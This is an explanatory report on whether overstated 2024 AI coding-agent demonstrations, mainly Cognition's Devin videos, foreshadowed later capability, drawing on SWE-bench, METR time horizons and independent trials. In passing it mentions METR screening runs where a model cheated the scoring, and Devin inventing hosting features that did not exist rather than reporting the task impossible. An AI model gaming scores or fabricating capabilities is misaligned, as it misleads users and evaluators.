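# Did the overstated AI agent demonstrations of 2024 foreshadow real capability or mislead forecasters?

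## What did the agent demonstrations of 2024 claim, and what was disputed?

In the AI agent demonstrations of 2024, companies used videos and showcase projects to present language models doing long stretches of work on their own, such as repairing software, building websites and taking freelance jobs. The best known featured Devin, which the startup Cognition launched on 12 March 2024 as the first "AI software engineer". Within weeks a programmer had criticized one of the Devin videos in detail, and when a small research lab tested the product for a month, it failed most of its tasks. By 2026, however, coding agents could do much of what the videos showed. In hindsight the videos can look like early evidence of real capability, or like advertising that happened to come before real progress. The difference matters to AI forecasters, who have to decide how far to believe the videos that companies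 keep releasing.

A demonstration here means an example of an AI system's work that its maker chose and presented. An independent measurement is a test whose tasks, scoring and reporting the maker does not control.

### Coding agents and how testers measure them

A language model on its own only produces text. A coding agent is a language model that uses extra software, called a scaffold, to write, run and correct code over many steps with little human help. The scaffold connects the model to tools such as a command line, a code editor and a web browser. It runs the model's commands, returns the results, stores a memory of earlier steps and repeats the cycle until the model stops or time runs out. Two agents built on the same model can perform very differently if their scaffolds differ, so an agent's score always measures the model and scaffold together.

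The standard test of such agents in 2024 was SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton and elsewhere had released in October 2023. It holds 2,294 problems from popular open-source Python projects. Each problem pairs a GitHub issue (a user's bug report or feature request) with the code change that resolved it. According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), that change must include at least one test that fails before the repair and passes after it. The tester gives the system the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood at the time, then runs the tests on the patch it returns. The issue counts as resolved only if every test passes, so Devin received no credit on one problem where it made the required edit in several files but missed two others.

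Some SWE-bench problems are unfair. Cognition describes one whose test requires the exact wording of an error message, which no system could guess from the issue. OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 issues that human developers had checked. It was released in August 2024, five months after Devin's launch. Scores on the subset can't be compared directly with scores on the full set.

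A time horizon measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model becomes unlikely to finish it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour fails about half the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The time horizon does not measure how long the model itself works, and it is several times shorter if the required success rate is 80% instead of 50%.

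### What Cognition claimed for Devin

Scott Wu, Cognition's chief executive, announced Devin in a blog post, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024). The post listed a series of abilities, with a short video for each, and then gave a benchmark score. On the social network X the same day, Cognition (2024) added that Devin had passed practical engineering interviews at leading AI companies. Together, the announcements made at least seven claims that rested on very different evidence, though people tended to treat them as one.

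| Claim | What Cognition offered in support | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Devin fixes bugs in open-source libraries | A repair to the logarithm calculations in sympy, a Python algebra library; the issue came from SWE-bench | Video |
| Devin completes real jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work | Code that runs a computer-vision model, followed by a report | Video |
| Devin builds and deploys websites | An interactive Game of Life, put online through a hosting service | Video |
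| Devin trains AI models | Set-up of fine-tuning (further training) for a language model, starting from a link to a research repository | Video |
| Devin resolves 13.86% of SWE-bench issues, against a previous best of 1.96% | 79 successes in 570 attempts | Cognition's own measurement |
| Devin passes engineering interviews | A sentence | None shown |
| Devin is an "AI software engineer" | The name | None possible without a definition |

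The benchmark score was the only measured claim, and Cognition measured it itself. The company randomly selected 570 issues, a quarter of the full set, and gave Devin only the text of each issue and 45 minutes. It deleted the later history of each project so that Devin could not look up the real fix, and it restored the test files after each run in case Devin had altered them. It also published its testing code and Devin's patches so that outsiders could check the scoring. With 570 issues, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, too small for luck in the choice of issues to explain Devin's lead over earlier systems.

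The comparison with 1.96% is less reliable than the 13.86% figure itself. The lower figure belonged to Claude 2, a model Anthropic released in 2023, working without an agent's scaffold. A keyword search picked out likely relevant files, and the model wrote a patch. When testers told Claude 2 exactly which files to edit, it reached 4.80%. Cognition acknowledged that neither figure was strictly comparable with an agent's and used the higher one in its chart. Devin's result is about three times that higher figure and seven times the 1.96% that Wu put first. Both gaps include whatever any competent scaffold would have added. Devin could run its code, read the error and try again, and 72% of its successes took more than ten minutes. Yuan and Chen (2026), in *Cognition*, a company profile for the investment firm Contrary, report that early versions of Devin relied on general models such as GPT-4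 Turbo, which other developers could also use.

Cognition's technical report on Devin was fairly candid. It described agents as "still in their infancy", reported that Devin failed on 86% of the issues, and included worked examples of failure, in one of which Devin edited the wrong part of the sympy library. Presumably few people read that far, whereas one Devin video had more than 30 million views, according to Yuan and Chen. They also quote Aravind Srinivas, head of the AI search company Perplexity, who thought Devin was the first agent to cross the human threshold and work "reliably", although nothing Cognition had published showed that it was reliable.

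### The Upwork video

Most of the dispute concerned one video. Wu's post introduced it by saying that Cognition had tried giving Devin real jobs on Upwork "and it could do those too". The post on X made the stronger claim that Devin had completed jobs, and the video's description went further, saying viewers would see Devin get paid.

In April 2024, Carl Brown, a software engineer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, published a video that closely compared the demonstration with the job advertisement and the public code repository that the job concerned. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* (2024) reproduces the advertisement. The customer wanted to run an existing computer-vision model and asked for "detailed instructions on how to do it in an EC2 instance in AWS" (a server rented from Amazon). Cognition pasted only the opening sentence of the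 advertisement into Devin's prompt, left out the request for instructions, and told Devin to figure it out. Devin then wrote and ran code that the customer had not requested.

Brown also found that at least one of the files in which Devin appears to find and fix bugs does not exist in the customer's repository. He inferred that Devin had written the file, errors included, earlier in the same session. The repository's own instructions still worked after a small change, so the job needed hardly any new code. According to The Information's summary of his findings, Devin seems to have taken more than six hours on a task that should take half an hour, and a viewer could detect the delay only from the timestamps in Devin's chat window.

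*The "First AI Software Engineer" Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks* (Tangermann, 2025) quotes Brown calling what Devin did "kind of impressive". The promise he called a lie was that viewers would see Devin get paid. That distinction seems right, because the video shows an agent setting up an unfamiliar project, running a model and reporting on the output with little visible help, but it does not show Devin meeting a customer's request or getting paid. Nor does it show that Devin would have failed to write the instructions, since nobody asked it to. Brown had no access to Devin and worked only from the video and public files, so his criticism applies much more to the presentation than to the product.

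Cognition's answer is hard to find. Yuan and Chen write that the company "responded to some of these criticisms", but they don't quote a response or say which criticisms it addressed.

### Answer.AI's trial

For most of 2024, only people Cognition invited could use Devin. General sale began in December, at $500 a month for a team. In January 2025, three members of Answer.AI, a small research and development lab, reported on a month of use in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025). They had given the agent 20 tasks from their own work and judged each result themselves. Fourteen failed, three succeeded and three were inconclusive. They published the whole list, which breaks down as follows.

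| Type of task | Successes | Inconclusive | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Carry out research | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analyse existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Modify an existing project | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Devin did complete some tasks. It moved data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet, guiding its user through the menus to set up access, and it built a planet tracker on instructions that Whitaker sent from his phone. It also succeeded at researching how to build a Discord bot; its code contained errors, but the user had wanted only an outline. When it failed, it often took a long time. One colleague spent several hours trying to get Devin to build a feature, gave up, and wrote it by hand in about 90 minutes. The team also asked Devin to deploy several applications in a way that the hosting service does not support. Devin worked on this for more than a day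 and invented features that the service did not have, whereas a human engineer would probably have said that it couldn't be done.

The team was most bothered that it could not tell beforehand which tasks would work. Tasks similar to its early successes failed in new ways. All three successes in the table were among the eleven tasks that did not start from existing code. This may reflect a pattern, but chance alone would produce that split about one time in seven. For a user, the unpredictability may be worse than the low success rate. An agent that reliably handles one kind of task is useful for that kind, but if nobody knows in advance which attempts will succeed, somebody has to check all of them.

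Twenty tasks are too few for a precise estimate. A 15% success rate in a sample that small is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 36%, even if the tasks were a random sample of programming work, which they were not. Several involved nbdev and FastHTML, tools from Answer.AI's own circle that few other programmers use, and Husain named trouble with internal tooling as a particular weakness. But the team was testing a version that Cognition had been improving for months since launch, so if anything the trial makes the March claims look more accurate than they were. The 15% is also close to the 13.86% that Cognition had measured. The tasks are too different for the match to mean much, but the result would have surprised someone who had only watched the videos and not someone who had taken the benchmark figure literally.

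A Stanford researcher who builds agents subscribed to Devin for a month at about the same time and gave a similar account in *Hands-on Experience with Devin* (2025). The essay sorts the failures, including those Answer.AI reported, into lapses of communication, planning, and awareness of the task and its surroundings. The researcher saw a growing gap between benchmark results and practical use. The best agents had reached 55% on SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the benchmark, while Devin completed three tasks in twenty. In a fixed test, an agent gets a complete problem statement and works alone, whereas real users change their minds, omit things, and want to step in halfway. The researcher still considered Devin "a solid step" towards useful agents.

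### Four kinds of overstatement

A demonstration is overstated if its presentation implies that the system had more ability, reliability or autonomy than it did at the time. Companies can overstate a demonstration in at least four ways, which mislead viewers about different things.

The mildest way to overstate a demonstration is to show only the best attempt. A selected success is evidence of ability, but almost no evidence of reliability, the share of attempts that succeed. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a success rate of 15%, ten attempts give an 80% chance of at least one success. The number of attempts behind the Devin videos is not public. 80 Level reports that the AI researcher Devansh noticed one sign of selection. The Upwork search box in the video contains the words "road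 damage", so Cognition had searched for a particular kind of job. 80 Level adds that choosing good examples is normal in promotional material.

A maker can also edit out time or human help. The finished work may be exactly as shown, but viewers get a false idea of how long it took or how much the agent did on its own. The six hours behind the Upwork video are an example.

Describing a task as harder than it was overstates the agent's ability. Cognition presented the Upwork job as messy freelance work and Devin's debugging as fixing someone else's code. If Brown is right, the job required little more than following the existing instructions, and some of the errors Devin fixed were its own.

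The most serious kind of overstatement is showing, or claiming to show, something the system did not do. The promise that viewers would watch Devin get paid is an example. This is worse than selecting or shortening a video, which still gives forecasters a real success to reason from. The Upwork video contains both real successes and claimed results that never happened, which is partly why some viewers called it a breakthrough and others called it a fraud.

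### Preview or noise

On the preview reading, the disputed demonstrations were early, informative signs of abilities that soon arrived. This is right only if two conditions hold. First, coding agents could do what the videos showed within a few years, reliably enough for outsiders to reproduce it. Dated independent measurements can settle this. Second, a person who watched the videos in March 2024 could forecast better than one who had seen only the benchmark scores. Evidence for this is harder to get, but the record of other disputed demonstrations helps. If most of the abilities they showed arrived on a similar schedule, an overstated video would be a decent sign of what is coming.

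The later arrival of these abilities does not by itself show that the demonstration was good evidence they were coming. Suppose that dependable coding agents had been fifteen years away in 2024. Cognition might still have filmed one good run, edited out the waiting and called the product an engineer. The more easily it could have made the same video in that case, the weaker the video was as evidence that dependable agents were close. The video was still some evidence, since a system with no ability could not have repaired sympy even once.

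On the noise reading, the disputed demonstrations gave forecasters little information and made their forecasts less accurate. This reading would gain support if the capabilities shown in other disputed demonstrations became real no more often than guesswork would suggest, or if the SWE-bench figures already contained all the useful information in the videos. Showing harm would also require forecasts recorded at the time that changed because of the demonstrations and became less accurate as a result. The error could be in either direction. Enthusiasts may have expected working AI engineers by the end of 2024, and sceptics who saw one video discredited may have dismissed agents for longer than the evidence justified. If forecasters mostly ignored the videos, the videos were noise but did no harm.

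Both readings can be partly true, because a demonstration can show the kind of work agents will do while misleading viewers about how often they succeed at it and when. The Devin videos were unreliable evidence, but viewers who concluded from them that agents would handle small software jobs within a couple of years drew a sound conclusion. Those who thought such an agent could already be hired for that work were likely to be disappointed, as Answer.AI was after a month with Devin.

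## When did coding agents come to do what the Devin videos showed, and why?

In January 2025, when Answer.AI reported disappointing results from a month of using Devin, users still couldn't rely on agents for most of the jobs in the launch videos. Within a few months, other agents could do jobs of that size about half the time, and around the end of the year they succeeded about four times in five. Agents therefore matched the March 2024 videos after about one year if succeeding half the time is enough, or after nearly two if the standard is four times in five. Cognition's claims that Devin earned money on Upwork and that it was a software engineer still lack support.

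### Scores on SWE-bench

Other agents soon beat Devin's 13.86% on the full SWE-bench. By August 2024 the leading agents resolved about 20% of its tasks, and that autumn the open-source agent OpenHands, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 29%. The same agent and model scored 53%, nearly twice as high, on the human-checked subset, SWE-bench Verified. Comparing Devin's 14% on the full benchmark with the 81% reached on Verified in late 2025 therefore exaggerates the progress. If the same ratio held for Devin, its launch score would correspond to roughly 25% on Verified.

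| Date | System | Benchmark | Score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 with keyword search | Full set | 1.96% | The benchmark's creators |
| March 2024 | Devin | A random quarter of the full set | 13.86% | Cognition |
| April 2024 | SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo | Full set | 12.47% | SWE-agent's developers |
| Autumn 2024 | OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Full set | 29% | OpenHands' developers |
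| Autumn 2024 | OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Verified | 53% | OpenHands' developers |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Verified | 62.3% | Anthropic |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Verified | 74.9% | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Verified | 80.9% | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Verified | 80.8% | Anthropic |

The companies that made the models ran most of the later tests themselves, choosing their own scaffolds and settings. The SWE-bench team, which doesn't sell models, provides an independent check with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of Python that does little more than let a model issue shell commands. With it, Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 65% of the SWE-bench Verified issues in July 2025, and Opus 4.5 resolved about 74% that November. The companies' own scores were a few points higher, but scores rose in the independent tests too.

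In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same, because faulty tests caused many of the remaining failures and models had seen some of the solutions in training. Passing the tests also didn't guarantee that a patch was good enough to use. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a summary of METR's research, reports that project maintainers rejected half of the patches that passed.

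### How long a job could agents finish?

Most SWE-bench issues are small repairs, so METR's time horizons better show how the size of a feasible job grew. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff run each model six times on every task, then look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring. The human times used to measure task length come mostly from contractors who average about five years' experience and don't know the project beforehand. A freelancer working on a stranger's code is in much the same position, so the measure fits the Devin videos well.

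The table below gives the 50% horizons, all measured on the enlarged set of 228 tasks that METR adopted in January 2026. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) and includes METR's March 2026 correction of a curve-fitting mistake. The figures in the earlier rows predate the correction.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
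|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 4 minutes | 2 to 8 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

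Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the time horizon roughly doubled while the SWE-bench Verified score stayed flat, another sign that the benchmark was saturated. METR was also running out of tasks long enough to measure the newest models. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR responded with a new set of tasks, including many that would take people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues used these tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) to estimate that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with METR's original estimate of seven months for 2019 to 2025. The faster pace matches the table, where the horizon grew about 200-fold between GPT-4 Turbo and Opus 4.6, or one doubling every three and a half months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated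 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that the models remained weaker at work requiring judgment than at coding.

An agent's success rate at its 50% horizon can vary widely from task to task. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Such an agent can be dependable for a user whose work falls in the first group and useless for someone else. GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 27 minutes for Opus 4.5. In early 2026, the best 80% horizon passed one hour.

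### Dating the launch claims

These measurements give approximate dates for when agents could do what Cognition claimed in March 2024. The dates are for the best agents of the time, and the last column gives the evidence for Devin itself.

| Launch claim | When some agent could do it | Lag in months | Evidence for Devin itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes bugs in open-source libraries | Over half the time by July 2025; about 80% in November 2025, on Anthropic's own figure | 16; 20 | Merge rates from 2025 |
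| Sets up and runs a stranger's computer-vision code | Half the time by February 2025; 80% around the start of 2026 | 11; about 22 | The launch video |
| Earns money on Upwork | Not established | Unmet | None |
| Builds and deploys a small website | Half the time by spring 2025, by inference | 11 to 13 | Some successes in Answer.AI's trial |
| Sets up the training of an AI model | December 2025, by inference | 21 | The launch video |
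| Resolves 13.86% of SWE-bench | April 2024 | Under 1 | Cognition's own test |
| Passes engineering interviews | November 2025, on Anthropic's own test | 20 | None |
| Is an "AI software engineer" | Not by November 2026 | Unmet | Cognition's review lists the gaps |

Carl Brown did the Upwork job himself in 36 minutes, according to ITPro's *The world's first AI software engineer isn't living up to expectations*, which gives a direct measure of its difficulty. The 50% horizon was well past that length by February 2025, and the 80% horizon passed it between Opus 4.5 and the first models of 2026. At Devin's launch, the job was about ten times longer than GPT-4 Turbo's 50% horizon. If Devin was running on that model, as Yuan and Chen report its early versions did, its six hours of aimless work are unsurprising. Brown's time comes from one person and one attempt, but horizons double every few months,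 so an error in it would not change the estimated date much. Had the job taken him an hour and a quarter, the date would be later by about one doubling period.

CORE-Bench, a test built by Princeton researchers, comes closest to the same kind of work. An agent has to install the software behind each of 90 published research papers, get it running and answer questions about the output. In September 2024 the best agent scored 21% on the hardest version. Opus 4.5 later scored 78%, which rose to 95% after Sayash Kapoor, one of the test's creators, corrected grading errors by hand. He declared the test solved in December 2025. The video in which Devin sets up a language model for fine-tuning also begins with a research repository, so December 2025 is a reasonable date for that claim as well. That date is cautious, since other agents may have managed an easy repository much earlier.

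An agent that can fix bugs can't necessarily earn money as a freelancer. In February 2025 OpenAI published SWE-Lancer, a test made from real software jobs that a company had posted on Upwork. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 26% of the programming jobs in the public part of the test. That is enough to earn something if a person picks the jobs and throws away the failures. But in October 2025 Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety tried agents on 240 freelance projects in many fields, including design and architecture, and the best agent did acceptable work on only 2.5%. Agents have improved a lot since then, but finding customers, working out what they want and collecting the fee without help would take abilities that a bug-fixing score doesn't measure.

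The date for websites is the least certain in the table. It rests on the assumptions that a competent developer would need an hour or two to put something like the Game of Life online, and that deployment is no harder for an agent than METR's other tasks. Devin's failed deployments in Answer.AI's trial are a reason to doubt the second assumption.

The closest later evidence on interviews comes from Anthropic, which reported in November 2025 that Opus 4.5 had scored higher than any human candidate on the two-hour take-home exam the company gives to performance engineers. Anthropic ran and marked the exam, so this is also a vendor's claim, but it is much more specific than Cognition's.

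Agents have been slowest to live up to Devin's job title, software engineer. In October 2026 Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, described a test of AI on the regular work of their research group, Epoch AI. In an earlier attempt by a colleague, AI had failed every task. This time the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch's tasks include graphic design and planning research, so the results don't settle whether AI can do a programmer's job, but they suggest that a job includes a good deal of work that coding tests leave out.

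### Two rewrites of 2026

By the middle of 2026, agents were taking on projects far larger than anything in the Devin videos. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, described how Anthropic's Claude translated it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig, so Claude averaged about 2,000 lines an hour, day and night, which is much faster than anyone can read code carefully. The engineer must have mostly directed the work and checked how the new program behaved.

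GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent in more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex. One engineer led most of the work, with support from a team. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the project would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

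As with the Devin videos, the people who chose and described these two projects had an interest in the product. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and GitHub sells Copilot. Still, it is hard to explain a port of half a million lines as flattering editing of a weak agent's work, and other programmers can inspect Bun's public source code. Rewriting suits agents unusually well, because the old program defines what the new one should do, and any difference in their behavior is a mistake the agent can find. The two projects are therefore not much evidence of how an agent would cope if nobody had yet worked out what to build.

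### Better models or better scaffolds?

The evidence mostly suggests that later agents did not copy something Cognition invented in early 2024, so the Devin videos were probably not a first look at the technology that succeeded.

On 2 April 2024, three weeks after Devin's launch, a group at Princeton released SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold. With GPT-4 Turbo it resolved 12.47% of the full SWE-bench. Devin's score was 1.4 percentage points higher, but the difference is not statistically significant (its standard error is about 1.6 points). Three weeks is too short a time to build and test a copy of Devin, so the Princeton group must have reached a similar result independently.

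The scaffold mattered a great deal at that stage. When the Princeton group gave GPT-4 Turbo the same issues with only a search tool to find relevant files, it resolved 1.31%. Letting the same model explore the code, run commands and correct itself raised the score more than ninefold. Most of the jump that made Devin look so startling came from this step, which at least two teams had taken by April 2024.

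From then on, most of the improvement came from better models. In October 2024, Anthropic published SWE-bench Verified results for three of its models, all run in the same simple scaffold with a shell, a file editor and a short prompt. Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, resolved 22% of the issues. The first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June, resolved 33%, and the updated version from October resolved 49%. The score more than doubled in seven months with no change to the scaffold. In late 2025, Opus 4.5 resolved about 74% with the very basic mini-SWE-agent and 80.9% in Anthropic's own set-up, so that set-up added about seven points.

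METR's results are similar. When it moved to new testing software in January 2026, it ran three models on its new tasks under both the old and new systems. GPT-4o had horizons of six and five minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 56 and 57, and o3 116 and 119. The effect of the scaffold is tiny next to the twentyfold difference between GPT-4o and o3. METR later tried Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, and found no significant improvement over its own.

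Kapoor's work on CORE-Bench is the best evidence that scaffolds matter. Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the benchmark's original 2024 scaffold and 78% in Claude Code. A poor scaffold can evidently hide much of what a strong model can do, perhaps because the older one was designed around the weaknesses of older models. But this doesn't show that scaffolds drove the progress, since nobody would expect GPT-4 Turbo to reach 78% in Claude Code.

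Cognition's *A review of OpenAI's o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* (2024), published that September, describes a similar experiment on a simplified version of Devin. Cognition's engineers replaced GPT-4o in parts of the agent with OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, and Devin improved significantly on the company's private benchmark. In one task, the agent gets an error message that names a package called emoji. The fix is to install an older version of the package, but the clue is on another library's web page, so inspecting the code where the error occurs doesn't help. Devin often went wrong here with GPT-4o, but with o1 it consistently looked up the problem and found the answer.

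Small improvements of this kind have large effects on long jobs. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such jobs, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. Real agents can notice and repair their mistakes, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it helps explain how something that looked like a lucky run in 2024 could become routine within two years.

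The models improved this quickly at coding partly because code is easy to check. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many problems and strengthens the behavior that led to success. This requires an automatic way to recognize success, which a program's tests provide. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and notes that AI companies have deliberately targeted both. It also warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

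The large gains in coding agents came from models that Anthropic, OpenAI and others trained after the Devin demonstration, and would very likely have arrived on much the same schedule if Cognition had never released a video. To predict those gains in March 2024, a forecaster needed to know how fast models would improve, and a video of one agent running on an existing model contained hardly any information about that.

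Cognition deserves some credit, because Devin already had the tools and the working loop that most coding agents still use. Cognition also trained models on Devin's successful runs, and by September 2024 the customer version depended on those models. But the company no longer presents its own models as essential. In *Devin's next commit*, Bessemer Venture Partners, one of its investors, describes Devin as software that can run on any leading model and writes that Cognition "gets better every time the underlying models do."

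### Devin's own record

Accounts of Devin's later history come mostly from Cognition, whose tone changed soon after the launch. In *The Making of Devin*, a conference talk that June, Wu (2024) showed a small web game for matching faces to names, which Devin had built that morning. The first version gave away the answers by displaying the names under the photographs. Wu admitted that the instructions may have been unclear, asked for several changes, and got a working game. He compared agents to "enthusiastic interns" who try hard and make mistakes, and said that people still had to decide what to build. This was also a demonstration, but it would have given viewers a fair idea of the product.

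In their September 2024 review, Cognition's engineers also acknowledged that Devin failed most of the time when a user asked for a dashboard that displays live data, a task they rated as medium difficulty. The same post gave the customer version of Devin a score of 74.2% on the private benchmark. Other AI agents mark each attempt against a list of criteria and award a score between 0 and 1, so 74.2% is Devin's average mark with partial credit, not the share of jobs it finished. The score is therefore compatible with Answer.AI's three successes in twenty a few months later.

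In a June 2025 talk hosted by AI Engineer (2025), Wu claimed that the amount of coding work agents could take on had been growing 16- to 64-fold a year. The claim has no clear unit. If it refers to the length of tasks, the lower figure is close to METR's trend for models released since 2024, about 17-fold a year, but that trend does not support the upper figure.

Later that year Cognition published a "performance review" of Devin. Cognition said that customers now merged 67% of Devin's pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), up from 34% a year earlier, and that Devin solved problems four times faster. Devin did best on tasks with clear requirements and checkable results that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. It had written about a third of the changes to Cognition's own web application. One customer reported that Devin took an average of a minute and a half to fix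 each vulnerability that a security scanner had found, compared with 30 minutes for a person.

The doubled merge rate is plausible, but a better agent may not explain all of the increase. Over a year, customers learn which jobs to hand over, and repetitive security fixes are easier to accept than new features. A less favorable outside count comes from *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025), which covers pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. In popular projects, maintainers accepted about half of Devin's pull requests, compared with roughly two-thirds of those from OpenAI's Codex and three-quarters of those from people. The two figures may both be accurate, because volunteers who run public projects have less reason to accept a change than a customer who asked for it.

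In its review, Cognition also wrote that Devin could not take an ambiguous project from start to finish on its own judgment, as a senior engineer could. Devin usually did worse when users added requirements after it had begun, and it needed to be given exact colours and spacing for visual design. Answer.AI and the Stanford researcher had described several of these failings in early 2025. Cognition had announced Devin as the first AI software engineer, but after 18 months it was describing something closer to a fast junior programmer who needs careful instructions.

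Cognition's 2026 figures are more dramatic. According to *More Devins in More Places*, Mercedes-Benz used Devin to cut a software modernization project from eight months to eight days, and the Brazilian bank Itaú fixes 70% of its security vulnerabilities automatically. The 2025 review had named both kinds of work as Devin's strengths, and after the Bun rewrite neither result sounds impossible. But Cognition chose which successes to publish, so running Answer.AI's 20 tasks again on the current Devin would give better evidence of how much the product has improved.

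## Did other disputed agent demonstrations from 2022 to 2024 also come true?

Devin alone can't show whether overstated demonstrations tend to come true. People still discuss its launch videos partly because coding agents later succeeded. Had progress stopped in 2024, the videos would probably have been forgotten, like many other start-up launches. Judging demonstrations by Devin therefore means selecting on the outcome, which makes success look more common than it is. A better test picks demonstrations by features that viewers could see at launch, and only then checks how each one turned out.

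### Six demonstrations

Each of the six cases below is a widely seen demonstration, from 2022 to 2024, of an AI agent acting for a user. Outsiders either publicly disputed each one or could not reproduce it at launch. Two cases fit these criteria loosely. Google's Gemini video showed a model talking with a person rather than carrying out tasks. Auto-GPT was free software that anyone could run, but people could not reproduce the success its fans advertised.

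An ability counts as generally available here once the public could use a product that had it without an invitation, even if the product often failed. Devin's lag of one to two years was based on a stricter standard, success rates of 50% and 80%, so it is not directly comparable with the lags here.

| Demonstration | What it showed | What outsiders objected to | When the ability became available | Who delivered it | Lag in months |
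|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adept's ACT-1, September 2022 | A model clicking and typing in a web browser | No public access and no technical details | October 2024, in beta | Anthropic | 25 |
| Auto-GPT, March 2023 | GPT-4 pursuing a broad goal by setting its own tasks | Endless loops, high bills, few finished jobs | December 2024 for research reports; not established for running a business | Google | 20 |
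| Humane AI Pin, November 2023 | A wearable assistant with a camera and no screen | Factual errors in the launch video; slow and unreliable in use | April 2024, in camera glasses | Meta | 5 |
| Google's Gemini video, December 2023 | Spoken conversation about live video | Google had used still images and typed prompts | December 2024 | OpenAI and Google | 12 |
| Rabbit r1, January 2024 | A handheld device that orders food and rides on request | Few supported services and frequent failures | January 2025 | OpenAI | 12 |
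| Apple's personalised Siri, June 2024 | Answers from a user's own messages and mail, and actions in apps | Apple postponed it in March 2025 without having let the press try it | September 2026, in beta | Apple, with Google | 27 |

All six abilities arrived at least in part, with a median lag of 16 months, but the products did much worse. Humane charged $699 for its pin, plus a subscription, and reviewers found it slow and often wrong. HP bought most of the company's assets in February 2025, and the pins stopped working that month. By then, Meta had for almost a year offered an assistant that could answer questions about the wearer's surroundings, in glasses that people were already buying. A forecaster who took Humane's video as a sign that wearable assistants were near would have been right, even though the pin failed.

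Rabbit's case is similar. A year after Rabbit showed its device, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser to order groceries and book tables, to American subscribers who paid $200 a month. Operator was not dependable. In Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of official results on a test of computer use, OpenAI's computer-use model completed about 31% of the tasks. By June 2026, agents did much better on the open web. Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 80 of 100 real web tasks. The run cost $581, or almost six dollars a task, and few people would pay that much for help with a small errand like ordering food.

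### Agents that operate a computer

Later measurements cover the kind of work shown by ACT-1, a model that the start-up Adept announced in *ACT-1* (2022) with several short videos. ACT-1 worked through a Chrome browser extension, which passed it a description of the page and let it click, type and scroll. In one video, a single typed sentence replaced ten or more clicks in Salesforce, a program for keeping customer records. In others, the model edited a spreadsheet, looked up information it lacked, and corrected a mistake after one piece of human feedback.

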